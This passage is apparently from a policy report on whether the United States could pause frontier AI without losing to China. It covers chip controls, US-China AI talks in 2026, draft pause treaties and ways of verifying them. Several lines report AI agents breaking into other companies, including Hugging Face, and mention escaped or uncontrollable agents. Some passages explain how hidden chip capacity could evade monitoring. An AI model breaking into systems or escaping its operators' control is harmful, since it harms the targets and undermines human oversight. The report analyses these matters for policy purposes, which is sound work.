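IFP's calculation suggests that a country can use its lead more than once, contrary to what the argument assumes, because the lead comes from having more chips. A country that slows down for a while and keeps its chips could recover some of the lost lead when it resumes, but not all of it, since it would still lack the research it postponed.

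Racing to build a lead may also use up the time the lead was meant to provide. If followers close half of every gap, two months of extra American progress add only one month of lead, and they bring dangerous capabilities closer for everyone.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that a bigger lead is always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

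The case for waiting has some merit, because Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to gain more when AI speeds up AI research. If so, the American lead could grow, and each month of it could become more valuable. But waiting works only if somebody recognises the right moment and a government is willing to act on it quickly. A small slowdown now would at least show whether the rules work, which is close to what the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for.

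### Would China find its own way?

Chinese AI companies may become more original if they can no longer copy US models. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. According to another report, he simply wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work.

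Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little computing power will find new methods faster than those with a lot. Testing ideas takes chips, and the richer laboratories can also pay for the best researchers. Chinese companies have produced important ideas, particularly for running models with fewer chips, but many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. American and Chinese developers also learn from each other, and Chinese developers publish more of their ideas.

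AI development is hardest at the frontier, where companies have nobody to copy. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese companies have been able to copy much of the results. If American progress slowed, they would have to do more of this work themselves, with far fewer chips. They would probably keep advancing, but more slowly than now.

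### Chips and stolen models

The 16-fold advantage could shrink without any change in research, because Chinese companies can get American chips. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to provide about two-thirds of China's computing power for AI by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year. Smugglers brought in others, in one case labeled with a made-up brand. Renting is the largest source of access. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

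China cannot easily replace these chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much computing power for AI as China does, and American and Dutch controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. Epoch AI lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

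An American limit on computing power could make things worse by freeing chips for buyers in other countries. American customers now buy whatever Nvidia does not sell to China. If a law stopped them from using more chips, Nvidia would have a strong reason to look for buyers abroad and to lobby for permission to sell to them. To prevent this, the United States would need to pair the limit with strict export controls. David Sacks, when he advised President Trump on AI, warned that every month of the American lead mattered, yet he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

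Theft is the biggest gap in ChinaTalk's second scenario. The longer a company withholds a model, the further ahead of public models it is and the more a thief would gain. If someone copied the model's weights, a lead of 13 months could disappear in a day. A law that delays releases would therefore have to require good security too.

### Whether people and companies would leave

Researchers have so far tended to stay in the United States. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay much less and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian also argues that China's plentiful electricity and data would not let it exploit an American slowdown, because it lacks the chips to use the electricity and because Chinese and American companies mostly train their models on the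 same internet data.

These figures describe researchers who could do frontier work in the United States. A long halt would take away their interesting experiments and perhaps their salaries. Stanford's report already found a steep decline in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. Researchers who left could also go to countries other than China. When the city of Cambridge stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, Tom Maniatis moved to another state.

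Companies would find it harder to move. A frontier laboratory needs enormous data centres, and the United States has more than ten times as many data centres of all kinds as any other country. Moving would hardly be worthwhile to escape a short slowdown. After a few years, though, other countries could build what a departing company needs, and none of the estimates of China's lag accounts for this.

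If the United States slowed alone, customers might switch to Chinese models sooner. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight models are already ahead in popularity and that a slowdown would also give up the race to superintelligence. Alibaba's Qwen, one family of these models, was downloaded three billion times in six months. ChinaTalk replies that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Popularity is also a poor measure of who builds the most capable model, but it could give China money and influence even if its models remained less capable.

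### What Beijing might choose

These estimates concern what China could do, and its government might decide to do less. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would race on if America slowed "complete BS", but this is an opinion about China's intentions, which nobody outside its leadership can check. Astral Codex Ten argues that China may be in less of a hurry than Americans assume, because Chinese planners do not really believe in superintelligence and intend to follow a year or two behind while putting AI into factories, drones and robots.

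If that is right, an American slowdown would not make China speed up. China would not necessarily slow down too, since a government that sees little danger has no reason to hold back. But China would lose help, which counts as negative leakage in the earlier formula and would reduce the world's dangerous work even if China never agreed to anything.

### Why a ban is different

A slowdown would leave the United States in the lead, still advancing and with more chips than anyone else. A total ban on frontier development would not. The method used above can't estimate the effect of a ban, because it assumes a loss of 3.25 months for each halving of computing power, and no number of halvings brings computing power to zero.

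If American companies stopped for good, the figures imply that Chinese developers would reach the present American level in roughly seven months if they could keep copying existing models, and in roughly 13 if they could not. They might take longer if chip controls tightened, or less time if American chips and researchers became available. Once they caught up, they would have nobody to follow and would advance as fast as their own research and chips allowed.

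If the United States imposed a permanent ban without Chinese agreement, another country would probably take about a year to reach the level at which America had stopped, and any slower progress after that would add to the delay. That year could be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement. But the claim that the United States can slow down and stay ahead supports only a limited slowdown. People who want a ban need a different argument, such as that China would join it or that nobody should build these systems, regardless of which country is ahead.

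## Talks between the United States and China, and wider diplomacy

China would join an American halt only under an agreement, and by early December 2026 the two governments were far from reaching one. They had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow development.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, co-led the American delegation and later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. According to a Radio China report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the two sides exchanged views on technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments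 held no second round before President Biden left office.

That November Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House statement, which Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* quotes in Slovak, also called for prudence in developing military AI. China's account of the meeting included the same commitment. Neither country had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles, so the promise required little change from either, and nobody can verify that they are keeping it. It is still the most specific limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

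### The September agreement in two versions

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Working out its form took four months. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted an "incident line" for constant contact and said the next step would be to define shared protocols for the worst threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and non-state groups that use AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons.

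Both governments published the results at the end of Xi's state visit that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), listed the same two steps in almost the same words but did not mention the speed of AI development.

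The two versions differ on one small point, the name of the technology. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. When reporters asked about this, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Chinese texts still call it artificial intelligence. This difference is a reason to be cautious when American officials describe what Xi has agreed to.

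Neither government has defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That test was fairly clear, but an AI incident is harder to define. OpenAI's agents broke into other American companies in July, and nobody has explained whether such an event would require the United States to notify China. A government that reports an escaped agent also reveals what its laboratories can build and where their security failed, so both governments have a reason to prefer a narrow definition.

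A hotline is also useful only if both sides answer it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that is separate from the AI channel.

American officials quickly sought to limit the dialogue's scope. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. He was probably criticizing export controls, which the dialogue does not cover.

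### Shenzhen: what the leaders wrote and what they only said

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He also wanted to keep human judgment in charge of the technology, and he warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests would align. He described a way to manage competition and did not suggest that either country should compete less.

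Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account mentions no agreement on military AI. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the summit.

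The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the start of a large operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

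Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, since it fits the Chinese position on human control. But the leaders did not put it in writing, although they could have. On the same day, they and President Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Their decision to leave military AI to a television interview suggests that they had not settled the terms, or that one of them did not want to be held to a commitment.

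Trump promised at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had opposed regulation, but reports no details of the guardrails and no timetable for negotiating them.

| Subject | In an American text? | In a Chinese text? |
|---|---|---|
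| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI always under human control, November 2026 | No | Yes, as Xi's view |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | No, only Bessent's interview | No |
| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | No, only Trump's remarks | No |
| Slower AI development | No | No |

It is unclear whether any session of the dialogue has taken place. According to both September texts, an exchange was due in or by November. The Korea Times took this exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a separate session.

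### How officials received the calls for a slowdown

American officials treated stopping AI development as something that would benefit China. After the September summit Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent argued in November that the country had to stay ahead to protect itself. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". If that were true, a halt would deprive the United States of its best defence as well as its lead. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the best-documented AI attack of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face.

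Bessent also doubted the companies' sincerity, criticising laboratories that put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent while lobbying for protection from lawsuits. The companies that warned about AI therefore had trouble convincing their own government of their good faith, and a foreign government would be harder to convince.

Trump's position had softened a little by the time he left Shenzhen. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The same week, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

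The Chinese newspaper Global Times had dismissed Amodei's September proposal as containment, and it published a milder version of this view after Shenzhen. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thought that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. This fairly describes what Bessent and Trump had said in public.

These reactions are weak evidence that Beijing does not see restraint by American companies as good faith. The Global Times was responding to a proposal that combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls, and nobody has yet offered China a slowdown without those controls. Its response also came two months before Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run.

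Beijing also had a simpler reason to discount the companies' restraint. A company's sacrifice is evidence of that company's intentions, but it is evidence of the country's intentions only if the government supports it. In Kydd's terms, the companies were sending the signal, but the US government's intentions were the ones that mattered, and Trump had publicly opposed restraint. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, yet a Chinese official looking for a change in American policy would have found a president promising not to slow down.

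The same problem exists in the other direction. American restrictions probably helped delay Z.ai's flagship model in November. If a Chinese company ever held back a model for safety, Americans might well see that delay, too, as proof that the controls were working.

### Chip controls during the talks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By November 2026, the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200. Bessent said they were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own chips. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

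Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined total from linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading work across them. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve a covered company.

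The limit is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 15,824. The limit is therefore about 758 of these chips, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their top speed, a common rate in large training runs, 758 chips would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the regulatory threshold mentioned earlier. The rule lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for experiments but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The 300 servers that Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 would have been well over the limit if each held the usual eight H100s.

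The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the suppliers knew of a forbidden use. The rule is unusually intrusive for a unilateral measure. It will give Washington a partial record of who rents large amounts of computing power around the world, and an agreement to pause would also need such a record.

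The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent was thus preparing a dialogue on shared risks while his department drafted new limits on China's access to chips. He sees no contradiction, but the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

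Trump put off tougher chip limits before his trip to China, and told reporters that you don't want to insult China "just before you get there". This restraint concerned the rivalry over chips, not how fast either country builds AI.

China's threat was credible. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and within weeks China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce. The two countries can clearly reciprocate quickly, but so far they have done so with trade restrictions and tariff cuts.

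In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a declaration with partner countries on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration is not binding and does not name China, but it refers to reducing coercive dependencies and keeping sensitive technology from countries of concern. China's foreign ministry said all parties should respect market principles and keep supply chains stable, while Chinese state media called the declaration an attempt to shut China out. The United States still does not fully trust all the signatories. Singapore is on the November rule's list of risky destinations, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate licence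 requirement for the Emirates.

### Wider bodies

Several international bodies deal with AI, and none of them can make a country or a company stop.

| Body | Members | Powers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, including the United States and China, with companies attending | Voluntary declarations | India hosted the fourth in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host in 2027 |
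| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Publishes assessments | Issued a preliminary report in July |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, along with companies, researchers and others | Discussion | First met in July, next due in New York in 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to states outside Europe; the United States, Britain and the EU have signed | Binds states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Still gathering ratifications |
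| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China | Joint tests and shared methods | Took a new name in December 2025 that stresses measurement and evaluation |

The summits produced the closest thing to a promise to stop that covers both American and Chinese developers. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu (now Z.ai), committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody enforces them. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own pledge to pause, which showed how easily a company can rewrite such a promise.

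The United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the panel and the dialogue, and the United States voted against the panel's proposed members. China supports a leading role for the UN and has proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. Because China is behind, it has less to lose from international rules on frontier AI, and it would gain a say in writing them.

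El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The panel may matter more in the long run. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed of AI development. Scientific assessments did persuade governments to act on ozone depletion, but by then the damage could be measured from the ground and companies were ready to make substitutes.

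The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these arrangements with legal force, but it exempts national security, does not cover defence, and does not limit how capable a model may be. The safety institutes have the technical staff to test frontier models, but China is not part of their network. That is the larger gap, because Chinese evaluators will need methods that the other countries' evaluators trust before anyone can confirm a joint pause.

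### What would survive if one side halted

If the United States stopped frontier development without an agreement, the incident channel would remain useful to both countries, since each would still have powerful models in use and would want to know if the other's agents had escaped. The exchange of testing methods would become less useful. American evaluators would no longer see the newest models, and after a year or two Chinese officials would have little to learn from those evaluators. The understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions is already weak, but a halt would not weaken it much further because it does not depend on how fast anyone builds AI.

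After a unilateral American halt, chip controls would become the main subject of talks with China. The United States could no longer trade its own halt for a Chinese one, but it could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese limits on training. China could use the same chips to break its promise, so the United States could sensibly make the offer only if it could monitor how the chips were used. If it kept the controls and asked for nothing, China would have good grounds for calling the halt containment, because it would still be unable to buy the chips it needed to take advantage of the halt.

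A Chinese halt might not lead the United States to stop too. It would remove the reason that Trump and Bessent give most often for racing, but both men want to stay ahead, and that would be easier if China stopped. They might also refuse to believe that China had stopped.

A trade dispute is more likely to threaten the talks than a halt to AI development by either country. Bessent and He lead both the tariff and AI negotiations, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by CNA, expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets. Another analyst told CNA that Beijing no longer knows whom it can talk to in Washington. The 2024 Geneva talks lapsed after one round, even though neither country had halted AI development.

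## Draft agreements and how they treat holdouts

American and Chinese officials have not publicly discussed terms for slowing AI, but researchers have drafted several agreements for them. Every draft has to deal with holdouts, the states or companies that stay outside the agreement and continue the restricted work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes cutting off their access to chips and, as a last resort, disabling their hardware. A group of academics proposes halting production of the chips that holdouts need. Other proposals would let the first party to stop resume its work if nobody else stops.

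### MIRI's treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes that the United States and China found a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would stop together and then recruit all the others. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

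The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ceiling is a tenth of the figure cited for the Compute Pause Button, and some well-known models already exceed it, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

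Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40 percent of top speed, would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in 18 days but take five years to reach the forbidden scale of 10²⁴.

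The draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable or the monitoring less reliable. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. The ban would still apply to people who went abroad, as American funding rules applied to Martin Cline's work in Israel and Italy in 1980. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-member country to continue banned research.

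Countries that join would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get technical help and a discount on the cost of monitoring. Those that stay out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused CFCs. If a state moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyber attacks on the project, and finally seize or disable the hardware. Members that cheat would face the same steps.

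Both founding countries would take risks. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose either country's secrets. Either country might also openly break the agreement and race, since both would still own many chips.

The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. A member may withdraw, but it must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large computing clusters, and it still faces enforcement afterwards if it races to develop AI.

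Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They would start with transparency and confidence-building, which is roughly where the American and Chinese talks are now.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a pause of about ten years that relies on chip design. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, designed to run finished models. Training also requires working out how each error should change the model's weights, and inference-only chips would restrict the operations needed for this.

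Some chips already have a single model's weights built into the circuits. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note that few companies want such chips because models go out of date quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

The plan depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the mirrors in those machines come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory they use. A handful of governments could therefore stop production.

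The United States and China would begin together, each only if it could verify the other's pause. New chips take time to make, so countries would first have to register their existing ones and limit them to inference, then retire them as replacements arrived. This would be the most dangerous period for both, because a country that scrapped its training chips much faster than the other could no longer respond if the other broke the deal. The plan would be safer if they retired chips in equal steps.

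Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Anyone who wanted to go well beyond that model would have to hide at least that many chips, or disguise what they were being used for over several months. He also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Holdouts would lose access to new training chips, lithography machines and materials. Fithian thinks that this could slow even a superpower a lot, but that forcing one to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. China also controls one of the bottlenecks, because it refines most of the world's rare earths. If cut off, it could withhold materials that the makers of inference-only chips would also need.

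How long the pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Laboratories under international control could keep some training chips for declared research. Ending the pause would be slow because factories would have to start making training chips again, which would give everyone time to notice.

### Restraint with conditions

A party can also make its own restraint conditional. It may promise to stop once named rivals do, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or once a shared warning sign appears, such as the failed safety test in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Or it may stop first and resume if the others do not stop.

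Irving (2026) defends pausing before others do in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too, on terms that suited it. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and work with other companies and countries towards a common definition of a pause. If others did not pause, the company would resume training.

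Irving disputes the idea that companies will agree more readily to pause if others do than to pause unconditionally. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. This is a good objection to Anthropic's promise, but a company that has paused needs the same kind of evidence to decide whether to resume.

A government could use the same method. Suppose the United States ordered a three-month halt to AI training and published the terms China would have to meet to match it, which were that named Chinese developers stop runs above a stated size and let inspectors confirm it. If China complied, both countries could renew their halts every three months, as the H5N1 researchers kept extending their pause. If China refused or later broke the terms, American training would resume. This is the trial stop from the repeated game described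 earlier, with the loss limited to three months.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple domestic version, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Companies could comply by using all their computing power for inference. The article recommends starting with simple measures like this one and moving to better but more difficult ones later.

A warning sign is harder to use as a trigger, because both governments have to recognise it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a slowdown that begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to change minds. The Hugging Face break-in did not lead either government to limit training. The two governments would need to agree on the trigger beforehand, but they have not defined what counts as an AI incident.

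Under this design, the only consequence for holdouts is that the race resumes, which does not penalize a government that wanted to race. The advantages are that nobody has to threaten force and that the first mover knows in advance how much it may lose.

### How earlier treaties ended

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how comparable treaties end, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None defines when the whole treaty would lapse because its purpose had been achieved. They mostly regulate what happens when a single state wants to leave.

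A state that withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty must say which extraordinary events led it to do so. This requirement has not prevented disputes. According to Finke, the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An AI agreement could end on a fixed date. Everyone can verify a date, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to resume at full speed. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments may not accept its judgement. Finke recommends combining the two, with an agreement that runs for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when further development is safe.

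States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a non-member obtained enough chips for a large training run and began building a data centre, members would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The notice period would be shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

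MIRI's 12-month notice period protects members from each other, whereas a short one would protect them from a holdout. If both the United States and China had joined, no holdout would come close to either in computing power, so the longer period would make more sense. If one of them stayed outside, having to wait 12 months to leave could be disastrous for the other.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

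Fithian told Nautilus that he and his co-authors assume each country wants to pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing, not that the two trust each other. On this view, a pact needs limits that outsiders can check and enforce, because a government that cannot prove its compliance gives the other little reason to pause. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors when the Soviet Union broke it, supports this argument.

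| Method | State of development in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, following sales records, visiting data centres | Usable now | May miss smuggled chips |
| Switching chips off and letting a rival inspect them | Usable now | Customers lose existing AI services |
| Checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what | Possible within about a year | Leaves out chips a country makes itself |
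| Foreign inspectors who read a company's logs, code and messages | Companies have the monitoring systems, but the access is only proposed | Exposes trade secrets |
| Auditing how a company divides its computing power | Proposed | Some misreporting would go unnoticed |
| Proving that chips only run approved models | No adequate prototype known | Cheats may hide training in the remaining capacity |
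| Replacing training chips with inference-only ones | Single-model chips exist, but the replacement is only proposed | Takes years |

The one-year estimate comes from Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They designed the checks to enforce American export controls but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching chips off as a last resort, for when states do not trust subtler monitoring.

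On-site inspectors might verify limits that chip monitoring cannot. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to frontier companies and read-only access to their records. The inspectors could then look for AI systems doing AI research on their own. This would be a large step, since Anthropic and OpenAI have so far not given full access even to evaluators they invited.

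Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job their chips run. In their example, capability research drops from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. They argue that robust audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size hardly matters if the aim is to slow down, but in a total halt, a company that hid 6 percent of its 100,000 chips would have 6,000 for secret training.

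Proving that chips run only approved models is the least developed of these methods, but the hardwired pause needs something like it until the old chips are gone. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways to make the proof convincing. Inspectors could account for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of their capacity could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which would let some training continue but is probably harder.

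Even good monitoring may become inadequate during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheater can reach the frozen frontier faster each year. In the model, cooperation remains worthwhile for 31.8 months, just over half of the planned five years, if monitoring costs are halved, and never starts if they are doubled.

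### If the United States halts and China does not join

If the United States stopped frontier training and China continued, Chinese developers would catch up in about 7 to 13 months, according to the estimates given earlier.

MIRI's draft is meant to have the United States and China stop together, so that neither continues while the other has stopped. If the United States formed a coalition with its allies but without China, the draft's rules for non-members would apply to China. The coalition would tighten chip controls, refuse Chinese AI services and impose sanctions. These measures could slow China, but China makes some of its own chips and could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The last steps, cyber attacks and seizing hardware, would mean attacking a nuclear power. The United States might then want to leave the treaty, but it would have to spend a year neutralising its own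 clusters while China caught up.

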